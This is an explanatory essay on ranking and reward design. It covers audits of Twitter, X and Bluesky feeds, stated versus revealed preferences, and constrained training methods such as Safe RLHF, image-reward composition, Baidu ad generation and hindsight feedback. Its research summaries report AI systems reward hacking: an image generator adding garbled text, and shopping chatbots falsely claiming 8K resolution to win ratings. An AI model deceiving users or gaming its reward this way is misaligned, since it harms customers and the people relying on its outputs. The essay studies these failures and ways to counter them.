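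A week may also be too short for a test. When Pinterest first penalized bad recommendations, the harm to less active users emerged only when the engineers kept measuring. Tests on individual users miss slower effects on the supply of videos, too. Creators have little reason to respond to a new ranker while it serves a small share of viewers. Once it serves everyone, they can start making whatever it scores highly, including videos that exploit its mistakes.

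### Retention as a measure of value

Retention has advantages over clicks. People can click on impulse, but they decide whether to return the next day after the impulse has passed. A feed full of misleading headlines may gain clicks today and lose readers by next month, and a company that measures retention will notice the loss. The Pinterest data fit this argument, since light clicking on many topics was a poor sign of future use after the researchers accounted for exposure.

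But people also return out of habit, because their friends are there, or because they know of no good alternative. Someone can open an app every day while wishing she could stop. If a better feed helped her cut down, a retention measure would count that as a failure. It would also penalise an efficient site, because a person who finds the right kitchen design in one visit has less reason to come back than someone who is still looking.

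These objections apply more to some services than others, so each company would have to check whether retention tracks benefit for its own users. It could randomly assign people to the old or new ranker for several months, then ask them, including those who had left, whether they were glad of the time they spent. It could also let people try both rankers and choose which to keep. If the ranker with better retention also did better on these measures, retention would be a reasonable proxy on that platform. The company would still need to repeat the check from time to time, because a ranker trained on retention may eventually bring people back without making them any happier.

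## Independent studies of social media feeds

Companies decide which results of their live tests to publish. Outside researchers can choose their own measures, such as whether people wanted to see the posts a feed showed them. They usually can't change a platform's ranker, so most record its output with a browser extension and survey users.

The large platforms rank posts mainly by engagement signals. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including reposting it, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. It didn't learn from people's comparisons of tweets, so studies of such feeds don't test reward models fitted to preference comparisons. The studies are still relevant because those models also use people's choices as evidence of what they value, and the studies measure how far people's behaviour departs from what they say they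 value.

### What Twitter's ranker added

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a Chrome extension for the study *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each user. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. They needed this chronological baseline to tell whether a feed contained angry tweets because of the ranker or because the user followed angry people.

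Participants rated all the tweets in random order, so they couldn't tell from the order which feed a tweet came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
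|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

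If the anger ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, or 70% for political tweets.

The last two rows matter most for the question of value. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the engagement signals carried some information about what they wanted. But they wanted the ranker's political tweets less than the most recent ones. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so the ranker held people's attention even though it chose political tweets they wanted less.

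Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their rankers for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed, because readers felt more of every emotion, good and bad.

People's politics may affect their judgement of who sounds angry, so the researchers also had GPT-4 answer the questions about each tweet's content, and the pattern was similar. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The ranker also influenced the baseline, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them, so the measured differences are probably smaller than its full effect.

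### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

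Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Tweets from the other side became rarer, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, so more of the remaining hostility was aimed at the other side. The new feed and Twitter's feed did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about the two sides.

In an earlier study of Facebook, ranking by stated preference had the opposite effect for race and religion, reducing people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, in which case asking them to reflect won't stop it. A designer who wants less hostility would have to make that a separate goal. They tried a mild version of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, which greatly reduced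 hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

This analysis was exploratory, and its feed was unrealistic in two ways that have opposite effects. It used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. It was also drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them already picked for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from political opponents, but the pool may have contained few such posts.

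### Values people hold and values X promotes

People's opinions of individual tweets don't show whether a feed suits their wider outlook. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 715 American X users, conducted in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own values using Schwartz's standard psychological theory, which distinguishes 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model fine-tuned on human ratings then estimated how strongly each post in their feeds expressed each value.

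The researchers checked which posts from accounts that participants followed X had promoted into the "For You" feed. If posts expressing a value were more likely to be promoted, X was amplifying that value. Posts about obeying rules, security in society and tradition had the largest increase in likelihood, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone were less likely to be promoted. The method doesn't cover posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, which also appear in "For You".

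For each participant, Epstein and colleagues compared the order of the 19 values by personal importance with their order in the feed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. People's values had an average correlation of 0.302 with those in the posts available from accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties. The average correlation with the values that X amplified was −0.150. People had chosen to follow accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but X then ranked the posts that matched those values less well higher.

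| Compared with the participant's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that X amplified, replication study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values that participants thought X amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts that participants liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts that participants reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts that participants replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

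An average of −0.150 is a modest misalignment, but the correlations varied widely between users. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.169 to −0.132, implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 across users. If the correlations followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of users had a feed that correlated positively with their values.

The partisan gap appeared in the main study and the preregistered replication, although the result for Republicans changed sign. Epstein and colleagues describe a single amplification coefficient for each value, which suggests that they compared everyone's values with the same set of coefficients. If so, the gap arose because Republicans hold more of the values that X amplifies, such as tradition, not because X ranked posts differently for the two parties.

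### Why replies may mislead a ranker

Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, so a ranker that learned only from them should not have strayed so far from those values. Replies, which did not follow this pattern, made up just 6.8% of engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post she dislikes, the ranker counts her reply as interest and shows her more such posts, and she argues with those too. Republicans would be less prone to this if the posts they see and reply to are closer to their values.

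The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 engagements with scored posts, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding depends on about 65 replies, divided between the parties. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test of the mechanism. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

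X has partly confirmed the role of replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a response to the study by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". According to Bier, X had recently multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The size of the effect is the company's own estimate. But the change makes sense, because a reply to a friend is usually conversation, while a reply to a stranger's political post is often an argument and so weaker evidence of preference.

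### A randomised comparison of three feeds

Audits compare a ranker's output with a baseline, but nobody in the Twitter and X studies used a different feed over time. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a field experiment that a team led by William Brady ran using this feature. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, and surveyed them every week.

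One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive discussion. Before the election, moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one, and after it they were nearly 80% more common. People who used the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

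After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Because the study assigned feeds at random, this is some of the best evidence that a feed can contain less outrage without becoming less pleasant to use. The diversified feed changed several things at once, so the study doesn't show which change made the difference. Bluesky's users also lean left, and people on a platform with more political conflict might react differently.

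The engagement feed did not significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared, which complicates the comparison with commercial platforms. Either the feed was not very good at raising engagement, or eight weeks was too short for a change to show. A commercial ranker that does raise engagement might amplify outrage more than this feed did, or might please its users more.

### People who want better news than they click on

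The gap between what people say they want and what they do is easiest to see in news, where many people have a view of what they ought to read. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this gap in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan outlets. Participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

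Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not clearly engage with them more. This result can't show how common such a gap between coins and engagement is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people who did not show one. They excluded only four of the 38 otherwise eligible people for this reason, but the criterion for a gap was easy to meet. A participant met it by engaging with low-quality news after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Some of the difference between the two tasks may also come from the time limit, because reading a post takes more than a few seconds. Someone with only a minute may glance at a meme and skip a long article that they would gladly read later.

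In follow-up interviews, participants built a feed from 15 posts for an invented person, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist or a 21-year-old conservative. Kim and colleagues chose this format because people might exaggerate their good taste if asked about themselves. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random selections did (p = 0.01), and more trustworthy sources appeared near the top.

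They also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues' finding that stated preferences favour agreeable posts, but the study's design may explain the difference. The researchers had chosen posts from across the political spectrum, and participants were choosing for somebody else. People may think a young activist should hear from the other side without wanting to hear from it themselves. Having participants choose for an invented person removes one source of bias, but only by asking them a slightly different question.

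### Feeds that users set by value

If people can say what they value, a platform could rank posts by it directly. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X, using the same 19 values. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. Then

score = weight₁ · strength₁ + weight₂ · strength₂ + … + weight₁₉ · strength₁₉

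If a user gives caring a weight of 1, power a weight of −0.5 and everything else a weight of 0, a post with 4 for caring and 0 for power scores 4. A post with 5 for caring and 6 for power, such as one in which a politician boasts about helping the poor, scores 2 and ranks lower. The GPT-4o scores were a little closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The system re-ranked posts from each person's own "For You" feed by one of that person's top values, and showed the result beside the original ranking without saying which was which. In 76.1% of trials, participants correctly identified the re-ranked feed as the one with more of that value. More than a third were right all four times, which would happen 6% of the time by guessing. Everyone recognised the feeds re-ranked by preservation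 of nature, but participants recognised those re-ranked by not upsetting others 47.1% of the time, no better than chance.

A second experiment gave 250 participants sliders for all 19 values. The resulting feed became harder to recognise as participants adjusted more values, though this effect levelled off. Their settings often matched their personal values, which supports the X audit's assumption that people's general values are related to what they want in a feed. The order of posts in the re-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (average correlation 0.06).

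Both experiments tested whether people could recognise their values in a feed, not whether they liked the feed or would keep using it. Someone who cares deeply about nature may correctly identify the feed full of forests and still prefer the one with jokes. The sliders could also only reorder posts that X's engagement ranker had already selected.

Epstein worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see nothing that challenges their values, and told 404 Media that this would be "a very scary and dark reality". Designers can apply one rule to everybody instead of relying on each user's wishes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested such a rule on X without the company's help, using a language model to detect eight kinds of antidemocratic and hostile content as the feed loaded. According to Milli and colleagues, moving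 hostile posts down in this way did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Such a rule protects people from hostility towards groups they dislike, which their own settings might not, but somebody has to decide what counts as hostile.

### Whether behaviour or surveys mislead

These studies may show that engagement is an inaccurate measure of what people want, as in Shirali's model of viewers with inconsistent preferences. Alternatively, the surveys may be inaccurate, and people who ask for careful reporting but read scandal may in fact prefer scandal. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because people can say they want careful reporting without any effort, and may give the answer they think a researcher wants.

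Milli and colleagues randomised the order of the tweets, but that doesn't rule out participants answering to look good. If people say no to angry political posts because saying yes would look bad, the ranked feed will lose more approval than the chronological one, since it contains more of those posts. However, participants rejected attacks on their own side and kept attacks on the other. People trying to impress a researcher would presumably have rejected both, unless their circles consider hostility towards the other party respectable.

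Evidence from companies also suggests that survey answers are meaningful. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, and viewers of Facebook Reels engaged more after Meta added its survey model. It is hard to see why people would keep returning if the answers had nothing to do with what they want.

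Engagement also reflects real enjoyment. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed reading it more, but afterwards they were less likely to feel that their time had been well spent, less willing to pay for the service and less inclined to use it again. This favours the first interpretation, especially because the result doesn't depend only on which answer sounds more admirable. Records of payments and visits over several months would strengthen the evidence.

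Researchers could test the two readings by giving survey answers real consequences. They could tell a random half of participants that their answers will determine their feed for the next month, and then follow through. People in that half who would otherwise only claim to want serious news would have a reason to admit that they prefer scandal. If the two halves gave similar answers, the surveys would be more credible.

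A second experiment could add a pause of a few seconds before a reply or a click takes effect. If engagement reflects settled preferences, the pause should affect all kinds of posts about equally. If much of it is impulsive, engagement should fall most on the posts that people say they don't want. It would also help if researchers asked people why they replied, because someone who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be glad she did and still not want to see more claims like it.

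People's behavior after choosing a feed would be harder to interpret. A user might pick the serious feed, switch back to the old one after a week, and never return. She may have given her survey answer to look good, or the serious feed may have been badly made. If she instead keeps switching back to the serious feed every Monday, it seems more likely that she wants it but struggles to stick with it. A single measurement of satisfaction would miss this difference, so the experiment would have to run for months.

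A user's answers about what she wants would still depend on what she had been shown. An experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), suggests that turning on the "For You" feed made people's political opinions more conservative, and that the change lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. If feeds do change opinions, researchers should record what people want before and after assigning them to a feed, and report both.

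## Experiments that balance usefulness, safety and honesty

Whatever people say they want from a feed, their answers cover only part of what a good feed should do. A viewer may want to see a dangerous stunt, or a false rumour that flatters her own side, and a system trained only on her wishes would show her both. Researchers working on chat assistants, including Yuntao Bai and colleagues in a 2022 paper, therefore divided the intended value into helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. These values need different definitions outside chat:

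| System | Usefulness | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Viewers are glad they saw the posts | The feed doesn't spread threats or dangerous stunts | The feed doesn't promote false claims or misleading headlines |
| Advertisement | Readers find something that suits them, and the advertiser makes a sale | The advertisement doesn't push harmful products or exploit an addiction | Its claims about the product and the price are true and complete |
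| Image generator | The picture fits the request and looks good | The generator doesn't undress or demean real people | Viewers don't mistake an invented scene for a real event |

A system that isn't useful fails its user, who usually notices at once, so clicks and comparisons record the failure fairly well. An unsafe output often harms someone else, such as the target of a threat or the person whose face appears in a picture. Dishonesty harms the user, but she may discover it weeks later or never. It also harms honest competitors, who lose the sale. Few of the third parties harmed by unsafe or dishonest outputs supply labels.

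### Sums, limits and vetoes

The simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum, as in the ranking formulas that add predicted clicks to predicted satisfaction. Designers can instead set a constraint, such as a minimum safety score, and choose the most useful output that meets it. They can also add a veto, a separate check that rejects any output with a particular fault, however well it scores otherwise.

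Suppose an advertiser has three wordings that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on usefulness and safety. With a weight of w on usefulness and 1 − w on safety, their totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either the first or the last total is always at least 5, so the middle wording never has the highest total. If the advertiser instead requires a score of at least 4 on each value, only the middle wording qualifies. The advertiser would also choose it by rejecting wordings that score below 4 on safety, then picking the more useful of the two that remain.

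No choice of weights would make the weighted sum select the middle wording, because it lies below the straight line joining the other two. If it scored (6, 6), the sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A limit can reject the wording that most people would probably prefer. For example, a wording that scores (3.9, 10) fails the test that one scoring (4, 4) passes. A strict limit may also leave no acceptable output, so the system needs a fallback, such as showing no advertisement.

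A limit on the average score allows outputs that a limit on every output would rule out. A policy that uses the (10, 0) wording 60% of the time and the (0, 10) wording 40% of the time averages 6 on usefulness and 4 on safety. It meets an average limit of 4 on each value and is more useful than the middle wording, so training under that limit would favour it. But six in ten readers would see the least safe wording.

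### Average limits and rare accidents

Engineers often settle for average limits because they are easier to train with. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to preference training for a chat assistant. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

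A limit needs a fixed point, which comparisons can't supply because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The workers therefore also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained the cost model to put unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. The policy then maximised the average of

reward − λ · cost

where λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. At any moment this is still a weighted sum. With the usual KL penalty, some fixed λ would in principle lead to the same final policy, but the designers would have to know it in advance. Adjusting λ lets them choose a limit instead of an exchange rate between help and harm.

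According to GPT-4's judgements, this method balanced the two goals better than any of seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the limit alone, because the researchers also collected new attack prompts and labels between rounds. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but required only the average to meet it because the stricter rule is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods for chat that require high statistical confidence that the limit is met, or restrict the whole distribution of costs.

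Relying on average cost is especially risky for robots, which may have rare but serious accidents. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others, so a few runs account for much of the total cost. Suppose nine runs in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 50. The average is 5, which exceeds a limit of 4. A Bradley-Terry model could rank every run correctly but give the bad one a cost of 20. The estimated average would then be 2, and the policy would appear to be within the limit.

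Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, identify this problem and propose training the cost model to place unsafe runs above a margin δ, not just above zero. They prove that the margin raises the learned cost of unsafe runs, but not that it raises the cost to the right level. Too large a margin could presumably make a robot needlessly cautious. In their tests on standard control tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones on both safety and reward.

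Researchers have also begun to set safety limits for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeVLA, which maximises task reward while keeping each kind of safety cost below a set limit. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalising average cost leaves some violations in place or makes robots too cautious. It proposes estimating the region in which the robot can operate safely, then having the policy pursue its task inside that region and focus on recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The safety scores came from a vision-language model, so the results are evidence about enforcing a limit rather than learning one from people's comparisons.

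A limit can also protect people who never use the system. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) trains an image generator to match the user's request while limiting how closely it reproduces pictures from its training data. This limit benefits photographers, but a user choosing between two attractive images has no reason to consider it.

### Four signals for an image generator

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined a sum with a partial veto in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of them work for Arena, a company that asks visitors to its website to choose between images from two unnamed generators. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million of these votes and repeated most of their experiments with PickScore.

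To measure requested content, they had a language model turn each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions. A vision-language model then answered the questions for each image, and the score was the share answered "yes". A similar checklist penalised unwanted additions, but only for the 31% of prompts that seemed to rule out extras, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background". It did not apply to prompts like "cat in red moccasins", which leave room for invention.

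The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two kinds of reward hacking. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. The researchers introduced an automated check for each problem.

The researchers rescaled the preference, content and additions scores to standard deviations above or below the average image, then added them with equal weights. If a check for reward hacking found a fault, they set any positive preference score to zero. For example, an image with 1.5 for preference and 0.5 for content would drop from 2.0 to 0.5 if it contained garbled text. This is gentler than rejecting the image, because the total reward can still be positive. Passing the check adds no reward, so training does not favor images that merely satisfy it.

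Two AI judges compared the trained generators with the original one, FLUX.2, on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the trained generator won:

| Signals used in training | Arena votes: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena votes: GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% | 42% | 46% | 52% |
| Requested content only (no preference model) | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
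| Preference and requested content | 59% | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| Same, with penalty for additions on every prompt | 60% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| Same, with penalty only on strict prompts | 64% | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| Same, with hacking checks as a veto | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Same, with hacking checks as a bonus | 53% | 47% | 42% | 41% |

Removing either of the two main signals clearly made the images worse. They lost detail without the preference model, while removing the content score led the generator to increasingly leave out things the prompt had asked for. Training on Arena preferences alone maintained the images' aesthetic quality but made them less faithful to the prompt, so a single preference score would have hidden the decline.

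The penalty for additions is harder to assess. Removing it lowered the win rate from 64% to 59% in one column but hardly changed it in two others. The penalty added 5.3 points, but less than one on 791 prompts from another source. Ban and colleagues associate it with a gain of 7.1 points, but that figure matches a later model, made by averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the hacking checks.

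Removing the hacking veto did not clearly change the overall win rate, given each figure's margin of error of about 2.5 points. But the generators trained with and without the veto failed on different prompts, and the averaged model did best, at 66% when judged by Gemini. Using the same checks as a bonus worked much worse than using them as a veto. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained each version once and reported the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts used to calculate the figures.

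People also preferred the averaged model to the original generator. In blind votes on Arena's website, it was rated 69 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These votes are better evidence than an AI judge's opinion, but they measure the same kind of preference that the reward model learned. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. Earlier audits had found that optimising for PickScore increased nudity, which neither hacking check measures.

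### Quality, diversity and sales at Baidu

In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted advertisements on Baidu's search engine to produce as many conversions as possible while meeting minimum levels of quality and diversity. A conversion is a click that leads to the action the advertiser wants. Solving that problem directly was difficult at Baidu's scale, so they turned the minimums into rewards and penalties within a single combined reward.

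A model that predicts clicks and conversions supplied the sales reward, so the signal is outcome feedback and not preference comparisons. Quality covered length, format, relevance, factual correctness and risks such as exaggerated claims. The diversity reward penalised overused phrases, because people tire of seeing the same wording. The researchers added these rewards one at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps:

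| Rewards used | Length and format | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Correctness, relevance and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.937 | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.834 | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.824 | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Correctness, relevance and risk added | 0.812 | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Penalties aimed at particular words | 0.815 | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

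Training for conversions more than tripled the predicted rate, but the texts became less correct, less relevant or riskier, and much more repetitive. Rewarding the neglected qualities restored them, but the predicted conversion rate fell by more than half from its peak. The researchers didn't show the intermediate models' texts to customers, so the peak, and therefore the drop, could partly reflect errors in the prediction model. Conversions also rose more slowly as the researchers added goals, so longer training might have recovered some of the difference.

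In the last row, the researchers kept the same goals but penalised the specific words that caused a diversity or risk problem, instead of penalising the whole text as they had before. Every score rose at least slightly, so part of the apparent conflict came from a crude training signal.

In a live test, the finished system raised conversions by 9.19% over an older production model. A more recent model, trained to imitate successful advertisements, had raised them by 5.25%, so the finished system's gain over that model was about 3.7%. Baidu's automated compliance screen passed 73% of the older model's texts, 83% of the imitation model's and 94% of the finished system's, so about one in 17 of the finished system's texts still failed. A penalty in a combined reward only discourages violations, so a company that wants to keep them from readers still needs to block texts that fail the screen.

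As with AdLlama, none of these results shows whether customers were glad of what they bought.

### Judging advice after its consequences

An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes, so a seller can raise it by lying. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a shopping chatbot would become more honest if customers rated it after learning how their purchase had turned out. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as televisions, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one product or none.

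The researchers had a language model play the customer and collected 10,000 of its preference comparisons for training. The simulated customer chose between two conversations either right after deciding what to buy (immediate feedback) or after also learning whether the product met its requirement (hindsight feedback). They then trained chatbots on each set of comparisons, using either a reward model or DPO.

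A separate score measured the intended value. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

Chatbots trained on immediate feedback, using a reward model and reinforcement learning, received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 from simulated customers, but their average value to those customers was −0.71. This means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Some chatbots claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Chatbots trained on hindsight feedback had an average rating of 0.41 and an average value of 0.18.

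Next, 200 people each tried one of two chatbots in the same kind of task. Both chatbots were trained with DPO, still using simulated customers' choices.

| Result for human participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer (maximum 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
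| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The purchases were imaginary and the test covered only ten shopping situations, but participants were randomly assigned and the later differences were large.

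Labels given later reward deception less because the outcome doesn't depend on the customer's beliefs about it. If no television in the shop has 8K resolution, a false claim that one does makes her expect a good purchase and give a high rating. Once she has the television, the claim has no effect on its resolution, and she will prefer the chatbot that told her not to buy. In the theory of labellers who see only part of what happened, deception earns a higher rating by making them overestimate the outcome, and hindsight corrects that overestimate only for facts they learn. A customer who learns the resolution but never sees other shops' prices will still reward a chatbot that hides a bad deal.

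Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to collect labels is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes. An imperfect simulation can still work because it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so lying can't improve the simulated result. The value to customers was 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself and 0.18 when a much larger model did.

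How long customers need to wait depends on how long the consequences last. The researchers prove that after N periods of hindsight, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 each week and γ is 0.9, the error could still be 1.1 after 20 weeks, out of a possible lifetime total of 10. After 50 weeks it would be below 0.05. A few minutes are enough to check a television's resolution, but judging a course or a medical treatment could take years, and many people would stop answering.

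The other drawback is a lower immediate rating. The drop was tiny for human participants but large in the simulations, where much of the original rating came from false expectations. A seller that is paid for each sale would also lose revenue when customers correctly decide not to buy. Sellers who already record returns could use them as hindsight labels at little extra expense.

### Trade-offs and omissions

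When one value falls as another rises, the two may conflict, or the designers may have left one out of the reward. A trade-off is unavoidable only if every output that does better on one value does worse on the other. Otherwise, one value may have fallen because the reward didn't measure it, and engineers can restore it with little or no loss of the other.

In the image experiment, training on preferences alone made the generator less faithful to prompts, but adding a content score improved both faithfulness and the overall win rate. Training could also badly damage the ability of a second generator, Ideogram 4, to draw legible text, so the researchers added a reward for legible text. Ideogram 4 won only 27% of comparisons with its original version when trained on preferences alone, and 55% when trained with all the relevant signals.

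Evidence from other uses supports the same conclusion. Training models to persuade made their claims less accurate, but telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. On Facebook Reels, engagement rose while integrity violations fell, and ranking tweets by stated preference reduced hostility even though no one scored the tweets for it. Given these results, a fall in safety or honesty is weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, though the values may still conflict in some cases.

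The shop with no 8K televisions cannot truthfully sell a television to an informed customer who insists on 8K. This is a real conflict, but it is between the seller and the customer, since honesty serves the customer and only the seller loses by it. Describing it as a trade-off between usefulness and honesty obscures who the system is supposed to be useful to.

Engineers can look for omissions by adding the neglected value to the reward and training several policies with increasingly strict limits on it. If honesty improves at first with no loss of sales, the original shortfall came from leaving honesty out of the reward. If sales then start to fall, the remaining trade-off is real for that model and training method, though a better method may reduce it, as *ShieldVLA* did for robots. Varying a limit is more informative than varying a weight because a weighted sum can miss intermediate compromises.

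### Who sets the weights

In these experiments, researchers and engineers made the decisions. Ban and colleagues gave every signal a weight of 1 and found that this worked without tuning. But equal weights aren't neutral, because the scores are measured in standard deviations. Suppose a prompt has 18 content questions and the standard deviation of the content score is 0.1. Leaving out one object lowers the content score by 0.056, or 0.56 standard deviations, so an image without the object gets the same total if its preference score is 0.56 standard deviations higher. Nobody chose that trade-off, and it changes whenever the spread of scores changes.

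A language model also decided which prompts were strict enough for the penalty on additions to apply. It agreed with two of the researchers on 89.5% of a sample of 400 prompts, but the users who wrote the prompts took no part in the check.

Setting limits involves similar choices. Dai and colleagues defined 14 categories of harm and set the limit, while crowdworkers applied the definitions. Baidu's engineers chose the penalties, though the compliance screen was based on advertising regulations. Users can set some weights themselves, as they did with the value sliders for X, but a viewer's sliders don't reflect the values of the person a hostile post attacks.

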